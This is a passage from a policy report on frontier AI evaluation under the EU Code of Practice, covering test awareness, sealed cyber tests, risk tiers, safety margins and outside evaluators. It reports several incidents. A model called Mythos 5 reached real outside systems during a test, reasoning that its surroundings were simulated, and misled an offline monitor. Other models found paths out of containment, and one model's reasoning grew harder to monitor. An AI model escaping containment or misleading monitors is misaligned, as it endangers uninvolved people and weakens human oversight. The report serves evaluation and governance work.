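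Anthropic has since added the scenarios to its standard testing before release. It is also preparing longer tests that run for thousands of steps, tests with impossible tasks and tests with several agents. It has extended monitoring to nearly all of its internal use of agents, and no longer relies on such audits alone. This is sensible because monitoring a model's real work doesn't require testers to imitate a realistic setting.

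### A cyber test with and without the internet

Testers could make a test more realistic so that models are less likely to recognise it, but a more realistic test is also harder to contain. AISI had given the agent internet access because a capable human attacker would have it and because the agent needed to download tools. It had judged the risk of this access acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

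Suppose Heron's testers run a hacking challenge 40 times with open internet access and 40 times in a sealed environment. Heron solves it 26 times online and 14 times offline. The 12 extra successes could have several causes. Heron may have downloaded tools that any attacker would have, in which case the offline score understates the danger. It may have found a published solution, in which case the online score overstates the danger. Or it may have gone through the systems of someone who never agreed to take part, in which case the test also caused a security incident.

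The testers can safely recover part of the loss. If they copy common tools and manuals into the sealed environment and Heron then solves the challenge 23 times, most of the gap came from the missing tools and manuals. A well-stocked sealed test can therefore come close to an open one for measuring ability, but the testers would need other evidence of what Heron could do online to know how close.

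Tendencies are harder to measure this way. A sealed environment contains no strangers, so testers cannot see whether Heron would attack one. They can simulate the strangers, but Anthropic notes that messages written by an AI model may let Heron recognise the test. The lack of a working internet connection may do so too.

More realistic simulations may make models even more likely to conclude that they are in a simulation. Anthropic suspects that its models lean towards this conclusion because so many of their training environments are simulations. If those environments become convincing copies of real websites, a model may learn not to treat a convincing website as evidence that it is real. Anthropic's experiments with Opus 4.7 suggest that developers could work around this by training models to respect limits on what they may touch, whether or not it seems real.

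Evaluators can also word prompts so that they don't add to the confusion. The four models in Anthropic's incidents were given a false statement about their situation, and every later sign of a real network contradicted it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording remains a valid instruction even if a misconfigured network makes the old one false.

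The same rules call for a sealed environment by default, a check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, a challenge that can be solved, and a live monitor that ends a run when the model leaves its permitted scope. AISI has adopted similar measures and now requires a specific reason for granting internet access. AISI (2026) adds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

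Even a sealed environment needs testing. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that the company's own models found novel paths to the internet when told to attack the new containment. A provider that writes "no internet access" in its records should therefore be able to say who tried to disprove it and how hard.

Open tests can reveal behaviour that a developer did not expect after its pre-release audits, as AISI's test of Mythos 5 did for Anthropic. But the test put people who had no part in it at risk, and in AISI's worst case the main protection was an alert volunteer. Sealed tests are the better default for measuring ability. Where testers need the internet to study behaviour, they can allow a short list of sites and stop the run as soon as the model goes outside it. This would show how often a model breaks the limit, but not how far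 it would have gone.

### What a Model Report can still claim

A provider can still claim a good deal about a model's abilities even if the model recognises many of its tests. If Heron breaks into a practice network, it has the skill to do so, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the skill, so the provider needs some reason to think that Heron was trying, such as finding that further training on similar tasks barely raised its score.

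Bad behaviour also counts as evidence, even when the model has recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence of an alignment failure. One reasonable objection is that a model that correctly concludes that nobody in the test is real harms nobody, and might behave well in use. But Mythos 5 used the same reasoning on the real internet, which is the best argument for treating such behaviour as a failure. A provider that wants to discount a bad result should have to show that its model can reliably tell tests from real use, which Mythos 5 could not do in the middle of a long task.

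Good behaviour is the weakest evidence when a model may have recognised the test. Suppose Heron obeys an order to stop in all 1,000 runs of a test but writes in 700 of them that it suspects a test. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean runs would put the failure rate below about 0.3%. Only the other 300 runs are evidence of how Heron behaves when it voices no suspicion, and they put the limit at about 1%. If Heron silently suspected a test in half of those 300, the limit rises to 2%. The calculation also assumes that the remaining runs resemble real use, which is a question of external validity.

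The company should give the AI Office the rate of voiced suspicion for each evaluation and explain how it measured that rate. The five random samples that the Code requires are too few to reveal the rate. If voiced suspicion occurs in a fifth of Heron's runs, there is about a one-in-three chance (0.8^5) that none of the five samples contains any.

A report can also rely more on safeguards that do not depend on the model behaving well. Claims about these safeguards are easier to check, since a company can run its monitors over records of past incidents. When Anthropic did this, its new live monitors for escape attempts reliably caught the behaviour. Its new offline monitors, which also read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they were misled by the model's claims that its surroundings were simulated. A report that listed only "monitoring" as a safeguard would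 have hidden this difference.

The conclusion will usually be hedged. In a report on Anthropic's models as of summer 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". They published the report with an independent review by METR. Under the Code, a company may give a verbal estimate like this, but it must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would fail. For Heron, one of those conditions is that the model behaves worse when it does not suspect a test, and the company should say how many of its runs could have detected that.

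## Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

The Code requires providers to use risk modelling, risk estimation, risk tiers and a safety margin to decide from test results whether they may release a model. A verbal estimate such as "very low" does not settle that decision. Providers choose nearly all the numbers used in these steps.

### How the parts fit together

A provider uses risk modelling to trace the steps from its model to a harm, and risk estimation to assign that harm a probability and a severity. It then uses its risk tiers and safety margin to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

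Suppose the risk model for Heron shows that most amateurs who try to grow a pathogen fail because their cultures die. The company then knows to test how well Heron can diagnose and rescue failed cultures. The estimate indicates how much more likely an attack becomes if Heron does this well. The company sets a tier at the skill level where the added risk would be too high without stronger safeguards. The margin determines how close Heron may come to that level before the company treats it as having reached it.

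A company can still release a model that has reached a tier if safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. Its Framework must describe the safeguards required at each tier. The European Commission's text of the Code also requires the company to act early if it can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. The company may use other criteria for risks that tiers do not suit, but it must use tiers for the four compulsory risks. OpenAI's public summary sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires them because it is one of those four risks.

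### A score of 38% and a tier of 50%

Suppose Heron's company sets a tier at 50% success on 100 practical biology tasks. Heron solves 38 of them, so it looks safely below the tier.

The model scored 38% on the 100 tasks, but a different set of 100 similar tasks would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points, so the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 38 + 1.96 × 4.9, or about 47.5%. The testers also expect that an attacker with better tools and prompts could raise the model's score by another 8 percentage points.

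| What the company allows for | Figure it compares with 50% | Has Heron reached the tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% | No |
| Better elicitation | 46% | No |
| Sampling error | 47.5% | No |
| Both | 55.5% | Yes |

All four rows use the same test result, so the decision depends entirely on the margin. Adding the two allowances is cautious. A less cautious company could argue that its best estimate of Heron's true success rate is 46%, which leaves about a one-in-five chance that the rate is 50% or more. The company can't use statistics to decide whether one in five is too high, because that depends on how bad the harm would be.

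More testing helps only up to a point. If the score stays the same, the last row falls to 50.8% with 400 tasks and to 49%, just under the tier, with 1,000. Adding tasks doesn't change the 8 points for elicitation, which are the less certain part.

The Code requires a margin that is "appropriate" for the risk. The margin must account for weak elicitation, the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, later improvements in the model and the chance that somebody gets round the safeguards. The Code does not specify how large any of these allowances should be or how to combine them. Two companies could therefore follow the Code honestly, get the same score and reach opposite decisions about whether the risk is acceptable.

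Companies have struggled to quantify the safety margin. In its first policy, Anthropic promised a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in a model's scale. In October 2024, it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. Google DeepMind used a margin of time in an earlier version of its framework, setting an "alert threshold" to warn that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. OpenAI refers to "appropriate safety margins" in its public summary without giving a figure.

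### Attempts to put numbers on the harm

The example took the 50% tier as given. To justify it, the company would have to explain why a model just below 50% poses an acceptable risk, which requires some estimate of the harm.

Suppose 100 people a year seriously try to start an outbreak. Each has a 1% chance of obtaining a pathogen, then a 2% chance of growing it, then a 5% chance of spreading it. Each person therefore has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting an outbreak, and the whole group has about a 0.1% chance a year. If Heron raises the chance of growing the pathogen from 2% to 6%, the group's chance rises to about 0.3%, so Heron adds about a 1 in 500 chance of an outbreak each year.

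The multiplication is easy, but the inputs are guesses. If the estimates of the number of people and the three probabilities could each be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 3^4, or 81, in either direction. The added risk could then be anything from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 6.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) built nine models of cyberattacks and divided each attack into steps. Experts estimated how an AI model with a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The study also used language models as simulated experts, and combined the estimates by repeatedly drawing random values from each range. This method links a test score to an amount of harm, as the Code's steps require, but the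 link still rests on judgement.

For biology, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records about epidemics in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if a language model could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work, and fell back to 0.4% with strong safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA orders. Most experts expected models to reach that level around 2030 or later, but tests in 2025 suggested they already had. A company that relies on such forecasts should therefore allow a generous margin for later improvements in models.

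Experts disagree even more about loss of control. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median forecaster with a strong record gave 0.38%. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuading others, hardly narrowed the gap. The question covered all AI over most of a century, whereas a Model Report concerns one model. If the two groups' medians differ eightfold on the broad question, a company can find credible estimates to support very different decisions about its own model.

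### How companies define their tiers

Company frameworks mostly describe what a model can do rather than give probabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies, nine of which set capability thresholds. The thresholds for biological weapons are worded similarly but could lead to different decisions. Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's wording below comes from METR's December 2025 comparison, and Anthropic's comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

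| Company | What the model must be able to do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Give novices "meaningful" help to create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
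| Microsoft ("high" level) | Give "meaningful uplift" to an expert developing a novel threat, or to a moderately skilled person developing a known one | Not stated |

The baseline in the last column can determine whether a model reaches a risk tier. Because OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, a model can reach the tier even if it is no more helpful than rivals already on sale. Meta asks whether frontier AI would "uniquely enable" a threat, which a company could read as excusing a model that adds nothing to what rivals offer. If the baseline is updated as new models come out, a large total increase in risk can go unnoticed. Ten releases that each improve an attacker's chances by 10% over the previous one would together multiply those chances by about 2.6, though no single release would look important.

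None of these descriptions contains a number, yet the Code requires tiers to be measurable. A company therefore has to translate a word like "meaningful" into test scores. OpenAI sets the relevant scores in advance but leaves them out of its public summary. It makes the final decision through "holistic judgment". Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is still developing. METR reports that xAI and Magic, a coding company, rely more on benchmark scores. Outsiders can check a score more easily than a qualitative judgment, but the score is of little use if the benchmark measures the wrong thing.

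One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that automates AI research, is unusually exact. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic defines doubling to mean that if a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective scale, a doubled year brings an 81-fold one. Its staff would still have to judge what had caused the increase. Anthropic states that, for its thresholds in general, it cannot yet specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed them.

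### When a company cannot rule out a tier

OpenAI had to make this decision about cyberattacks twice within a year. In December 2025, it announced that it was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, *OpenAI*, Bloomberg, 2025). On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that an unreleased model called Astra had performed so strongly in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out the next level, "Critical". A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks when given only a general goal.

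OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, isolated its test environments and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 18 August it also announced a pause in its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The announcement came after an unreleased model had reached outside systems. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August.

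OpenAI released Astra in September, after concluding that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes significantly stronger protections against misuse and against harmful actions by the model itself. Even the highest level in OpenAI's rulebook therefore called for more safeguards but did not bar the release.

The release also raises a problem under the Code, which requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. The third and highest cyber tier in OpenAI's May summary repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, so if Astra is Critical, it has presumably reached that tier too. OpenAI may have added a fourth tier in the version it gave to the AI Office. Without one, its published framework would no longer describe any cyber capability that requires OpenAI to do more than it already does.

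Anthropic faced a similar decision in February 2026 over its earlier threshold for automating AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but conceded that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, similar to the one its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. This was a sensible precaution, since the extra analysis was a small burden compared with the harm a wrong guess could have caused.

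Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on. A company that can revise its criteria as its models approach them is not firmly bound by them. The Code does not prevent such revisions, but it requires a changelog that explains how and why the Framework changed, so the AI Office can at least see when a company has changed a threshold.

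### Safety cases

Providers need more than a threshold to explain why a model is safe enough. Engineers in safety-critical industries explain this in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* proposed that governments consider using safety cases to check compliance with future regulation. The justification that the Code requires in the Model Report is close to a safety case, though the Code does not use that term for the report.

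A safety case for Heron might start from the claim that the model does not significantly raise the chance of a biological attack. Three supporting claims could be that Heron cannot guide a novice through growing a pathogen, that filters block most requests for such help, and that thieves are unlikely to obtain an unfiltered copy. The score of 38% supports only the first. If better elicitation raises Heron's score above 50%, that claim fails and the argument depends on the other two, so a reader can see that the provider now needs much stronger evidence that the filters work.

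In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because the new abilities that emerge at each level make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) of METR doubts that the field is ready for outsiders to verify such arguments. Cotra thinks companies' current claims about loss of control are too imprecise to prove or disprove, and that nobody can confidently bound the risk even for the coming months. Cotra therefore wants outsiders to produce and publish more evidence first. This advice is right for loss of control, where a well-organised argument could make thin evidence look stronger than it is. It applies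 less to Heron's biology case, where the claims are specific enough to test.

### Who should set the criteria

A provider chooses its own risk tiers, tests and safety margin, decides whether its product passes, and earns money if it does. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that this arrangement hides value judgements inside technical reports.

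Martino Lena gives the example of Astra's capability tests, where testers could not tell whether the model was unable or unwilling to do the tasks it refused, and OpenAI counted those refusals as successes. This was cautious because it risks overstating the danger, but another company could choose differently. If 12 of Heron's 62 failures were refusals, counting them as successes would raise its score from 38% to 50% and put it in the higher tier without any change in the model. Lena also notes that OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment. Better measurement could show how much harder monitoring had become, but it could not settle whether that was acceptable.

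*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's April update, welcomes the changes but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviews more than 40 regulatory documents and finds detailed requirements for the structure of risk assessment but too little guidance on how to carry it out.

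Anthropic and OpenAI both support some outside role in deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Anthropic notes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements in the United States and compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and managing risk. Neither proposal would stop a company from using its own criteria in the meantime.

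A common reply is that regulators know too little to set thresholds. Martino Lena accepts much of this and calls fixed safety standards overly optimistic given how fast the technology is changing. If Anthropic cannot specify its evaluations in advance, with full access to its own models, the AI Office is unlikely to do better. Lena instead proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points where providers make value judgements. Each provider would have to explain its choice at every point, so the Office could compare companies without dictating the answers.

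Providers' special knowledge of language models is a reason to let them choose the tests, but not to let them decide how much harm is tolerable, because that decision doesn't require such knowledge. Aviation authorities require failures that would destroy an airliner to be extremely improbable, which they interpret as less than one in a billion per flight hour, and they leave the manufacturer to show that its design complies. A numerical limit works much better for aircraft than it would for Heron because aircraft makers have decades of failure data.

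Defenders of the Code can also point out that a signatory must justify how its tiers and margin keep the risk acceptable, and that the AI Office can reject that justification and use its enforcement powers. In Heron's case, the Office could ask why the company allowed for sampling error but not for elicitation. Because it sees every signatory's Framework, it could also ask why one company sets a tier at 50% when a competitor sets its own at 35%. If it did this consistently, its objections would gradually become a common standard.

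The Office's power to reject a provider's justification is a real check, though it has limits. The Office may raise its objection only after the model has gone on sale, and the Code sets no minimum margin for it to enforce. It has to show that a particular choice was inadequate, even though the provider knows more about the model. The power will matter most if the Office uses it early and publishes its reasons, so that other providers know what to expect.

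### One company and a whole society

Even a perfect estimate would not settle who may accept the risk. Suppose Heron adds a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an epidemic that kills a million people, which is 100 expected deaths a year. The company receives the revenue, while most of the people exposed to the risk have never used the model or agreed to the risk. If ten providers each accept this much risk under their own rules, and the risks add up, the yearly chance rises to 1 in 1,000 and the expected toll to 1,000 deaths a year.

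Anthropic also argued for loosening its commitments by pointing to the combined risk from all developers. That premise is sound, but it is also a reason for a public authority to limit the combined risk, since no single developer can.

In its reports, Anthropic also considers whether its models' benefits to the world justify their risks. The Code's rules on accepting a risk do not mention benefits. Weighing benefits against risks seems reasonable, because a model that speeds up vaccine research might save more people than it endangers, but a company is a poor judge of how much its own product benefits the world.

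The Code requires a provider to describe whether and how governments and other outsiders influence its decision to proceed, but the provider could comply by stating that they have no influence.

A company can estimate a risk, reduce it and decide what it is willing to answer for, but it has no standing to accept a chance of mass death on behalf of everyone else. Legislators and regulators have that standing, and they already set such limits for aircraft. For now, a legal limit on probability would be of little use, because a limit of 1 in 10,000 cannot decide a case where credible estimates run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The AI Office could act sooner on margins, for example by expecting every provider to add a documented allowance for better elicitation and then compare the upper end of the confidence interval with the tier. Under that rule, Heron would count as having reached its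 tier regardless of which company had built it.

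## Independent evaluators and their access

A common rule on margins would still start from the provider's own test results. Heron's company chose the 100 biology tasks, ran them and reported the score of 38%. An outsider can check that score only if they are independent of the company, know how to test for biological risk and have enough access to the model.

### Independent, qualified and with enough access

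The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes independence as freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. A qualified evaluator knows both the subject, such as virology, and how to test a model on it. Access is adequate if the evaluator can see and do enough to answer the question at hand.

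An evaluator can have any two of these and lack the third:

- Virologists at a university have no ties to Heron's company and test models well, but can use Heron only through its public website. Heron refuses most of their requests, so they learn little about what it knows.
- An auditing firm has no ties to the company either, and gets a copy of Heron without safeguards. It employs no biologists, so it cannot tell a working laboratory protocol from one that would kill the culture.
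- A team of former employees knows the subject and gets full access, but still holds shares in the company. Its report may be accurate, but the AI Office cannot tell whether a favourable finding owes anything to the shares.

### What the Code requires

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience of testing models. They must also keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets. The provider must give them adequate access, information, time and resources. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of these rules, the provider may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' tests without express permission. A provider that kept the questions could train its next model on them, and the evaluator would have to write a new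 test.

A provider does not need an outside evaluator for a risk if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it searched early and still failed to appoint anybody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must treat the missing outside evidence as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the exception in its Model Report.

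Heron is due for release on 1 June 2027. If the call takes four weeks, choosing evaluators and signing contracts another four, and testing four more, the company has to open the call by about 9 March.

The exception for failed searches is easy to abuse. Heron's company could issue a call that offers a low fee, access only to the public website and no right to publish. No good evaluator would apply, and the company could report that it had looked. The AI Office could reasonably refuse to count this as a search, but the Code does not specify the terms a call must offer. The exception also covers providers acting in good faith, such as one that needed a cyber test in August 2026, when several testers had paused their work.

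The Code also provides for outside testing after a model's release. The provider must give a suitable number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing customers' data, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

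### What each level of access reveals

| Access | What an evaluator can establish | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the finished product behaves for an ordinary customer | Almost none |
| Version with the fewest safeguards | What the model could do for somebody who got past the safeguards | A leak would put a dangerous tool in other hands |
| Reasoning traces | Whether the model voiced suspicion of a test, and how it reached an answer | Rivals could train their own models on leaked traces |
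| Model internals | How likely rare answers are, and how easily more training removes the safeguards | Greater risk of theft, and of revealing how the model works |
| Training information | Whether test questions were in the training data, and what the company trained the model to do | Exposes some of the company's most valuable secrets |
| Internal records | Whether the company reported all its results, and how its staff use and monitor the model | Exposes plans, incidents and possibly customers' data |

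Suppose an evaluator sends 50 virology questions to a model, Heron, through its public website, and Heron refuses them all. Heron may be unable to answer, or its safeguards may be blocking answers it could give. Its provider then gives the evaluator a "helpful-only" version, trained to help but not to refuse, and this version answers 40 questions correctly. The evaluator now knows that the danger depends on how well the safeguards work, which could not be learned from the refusals alone.

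The "internals" in the table include logits, activations and gradients. A language model writes by giving each possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability, and logits are the raw scores behind those probabilities. If Heron gives one dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who sees only the text needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator with the logits can calculate how likely that answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its words, even if Heron never writes it. The result is only a lower bound on the chance of Heron giving out the dangerous information, because Heron could word it in many other ways.

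Activations are the numbers a network computes as it runs. They may give some evidence of information missing from the model's output, though the tools for reading them are still unreliable. Gradients show which small changes to a prompt, or to the model's weights, would make a given answer more likely. An evaluator can use them to search for prompts that get past the safeguards, or to train the model a little further and see whether its refusals disappear.

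Internal records can show whether a provider reported its results selectively. Suppose Heron's company tried five forms of elicitation on its biology tasks, got scores between 38% and 56%, and reported the 38%. An evaluator who tests the model again might also reach 56%, but would need the company's records to find out that the company had already seen that score. This is the best reason to go beyond testing the model, since a provider's choice of which results to report can matter more than any flaw in the tests.

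Giving evaluators more access also creates more targets for attackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public computer systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive in either incident. A stolen key to a helpful-only model would be far more useful to an attacker. Providers can reduce this risk by having evaluators work on the provider's equipment, but the provider then controls the machines on which evaluators take their notes.

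### What companies gave outside testers

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' outside testing with the Code, using their published documents and survey answers.

| Company | Outside testers | Deepest access described | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Versions from before release | Testers, after company review |
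| OpenAI | Nine named organisations | Helpful-only or base model | Testers, but with company approval for work done before release |
| Google DeepMind | Did not name them | Text only, with filters off | Company staff wrote the reports |
| xAI | Did not name them | Helpful-only or base model | Testers, after company review |
| Z.ai | An academy under China's industry ministry | Helpful-only or base model | Testers, once the model was out |
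| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | None mentioned | – | – |

The companies supplied these answers themselves, and the Institute's summary of them does not mention activations or gradients. Four of the five companies that described outside testing had switched off at least some safeguards for it, so the biggest gap was in how the results were handled. Google DeepMind's testers chose their own methods, but its internal experts then rated how harmful the model's answers were and wrote the reports, so the testers could find a problem but not decide how serious it would look.

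OpenAI's outside tests finished after the model was in wide use inside the company, while xAI and Z.ai answered that theirs came before broad internal use. The timing matters little for misuse by customers but a great deal for loss of control, because a model running on a company's own systems can do harm before it is released.

### Tests that need secret knowledge

Secrecy around nuclear weapons limits private evaluators' tests as well as OpenAI's own. An evaluator without a security clearance cannot tell whether Heron's answers about weapon design are right.

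A government expert with a security clearance can mark the answers, but the marks are also sensitive. If the company learned which 12 of Heron's 100 answers were correct, it would have 12 confirmed secrets. The expert can protect the secrets by reporting only a total or a verdict, but then the company does not know which knowledge to remove, and the AI Office cannot check the marking.

The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists the American and British government institutes as testers of OpenAI's model for chemical and biological abilities, but it lists no tester for nuclear or radiological ones. A European test of those abilities would need help from a member state, most obviously France, the only one with nuclear weapons. A government institute is free of the provider's influence, but it may want its own country's companies to succeed, and outsiders cannot check classified results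 for that bias.

### How the AI Office wants to score evaluators

The Code's criteria do not specify how much experience evaluators need or what financial ties are too close. The AI Office presented a proposal on both at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) had asked for people with experience of high-quality evaluations, such as red teaming and uplift studies, or with a strong record in policy work on the subject. The AI Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 took part.

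The Office published its report on the workshop on 21 October. According to the European Commission, the aim is to develop a system that scores evaluators on qualification and independence, and to communicate at least parts of it. Participants responded well overall but raised concerns. They wanted parts of the scoring clarified and suggested ways to score financial and management independence. The report gives the Office's current views, which may change as the field develops.

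Financial independence is hard to score because the obvious measure, the share of an evaluator's revenue that comes from the provider, can miss other financial ties. An evaluator with an income of €5 million that gets €2 million from Heron's company depends on it for 40% of its money, and a harsh report could put the evaluator out of business. A large consultancy might get less than 1% of its revenue from the same contract. But if it also sells products built on Heron to thousands of clients, a bad finding could cost it more than the evaluation fee.

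Adding the scores for qualification and independence could also favour an evaluator with little independence. An evaluator that scores 10 out of 10 for qualification and 2 for independence would outrank one that scores 6 and 5, although few people would trust a favourable report from the first. A minimum score on each criterion would prevent this, but it would also shrink the pool of evaluators, and a provider that could find nobody who met both minimums could then use the exception for failed searches.

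Providers could at least use published scores to see which evaluators they can safely hire. The scores would not cover everyone who might test a model under the Act, because the June call excluded the Scientific Panel and the independent experts whom the Commission can appoint for its own evaluations.

### How many organisations can do the work

Any count of independent evaluators depends on how strict the standard is. According to the European Commission, more than 70 organisations took part in an AI Office workshop on evaluations in December 2024. The network that grew out of it includes businesses and public bodies as well as research institutions, so the figure reflects interest in evaluations more than ability to test models for a provider. The 20 organisations selected in July 2026 met a stricter standard, though an organisation could qualify on the basis of its policy papers.

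The Future of Life Institute's comparison names ten outside testers across all eight developers. One is Microsoft's red team, which tested a model from OpenAI, in which Microsoft owns a large stake. Three others belong to the British, American and Chinese governments or answer to them. The other six are Apollo Research, FAR.AI, Gray Swan, METR, Pattern Labs and SecureBio. Six is a low estimate, because Google DeepMind and xAI used others that they did not name and the field has grown since.

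If ten providers each released two models a year and had each model tested for the four compulsory risks, they would need 80 outside evaluations a year. Six organisations would have to do more than 13 each, and most of them specialise. SecureBio covers biology, while METR and Apollo Research mainly test for loss of control. None of the six is listed for harmful manipulation, so a provider might struggle to find an established evaluator for that risk. University researchers who have run political persuasion trials on people may qualify, if the AI Office accepts that experience in place of work with companies' unreleased models.

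### Evaluators inside the company

In most outside tests, evaluators examine a nearly finished model for a short time. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines an embedded evaluation as one in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. These evaluators can follow a model through training and ask its developers why they built it as they did.

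METR had already tried a narrow version of this. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and METR reported in March 2026 that the exercise had uncovered several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had also found new weaknesses. Outsiders with access only to the finished product would find it almost impossible to test a monitoring system in this way.

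In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluation and pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive such access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, and that it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

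The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out what would make such arrangements credible:

- **Independence.** The company does not own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and does not make payment depend on what it finds. The evaluator has full editorial control.
- **Several views.** The company embeds more than one organisation and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
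- **Transparency.** Evaluators can speak to the board without a filter and publish their evidence. The company can redact only for a limited time and only for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- **Protection from retaliation.** An unflattering report must not bring a lawsuit or cost the evaluator its funding.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

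Some signatories, who signed in a personal capacity, work for organisations that would get the evaluation work, including METR, SecureBio and FAR.AI. But the letter sets a stricter standard than the evaluators' interests would suggest, since some of them would lose contracts under its ban on other business with the company.

On 18 September, the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced an arrangement that seems to break the letter's first condition. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead work that includes testing models and their safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

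If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, around 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture is very independent by that measure, but it has built so much of its own work on Claude that it has its own reasons to want Claude to be found safe. Anthropic concedes part of the problem and would prefer pooled or government funding, but it is paying directly because, as Stanciuc reports, neither exists yet.

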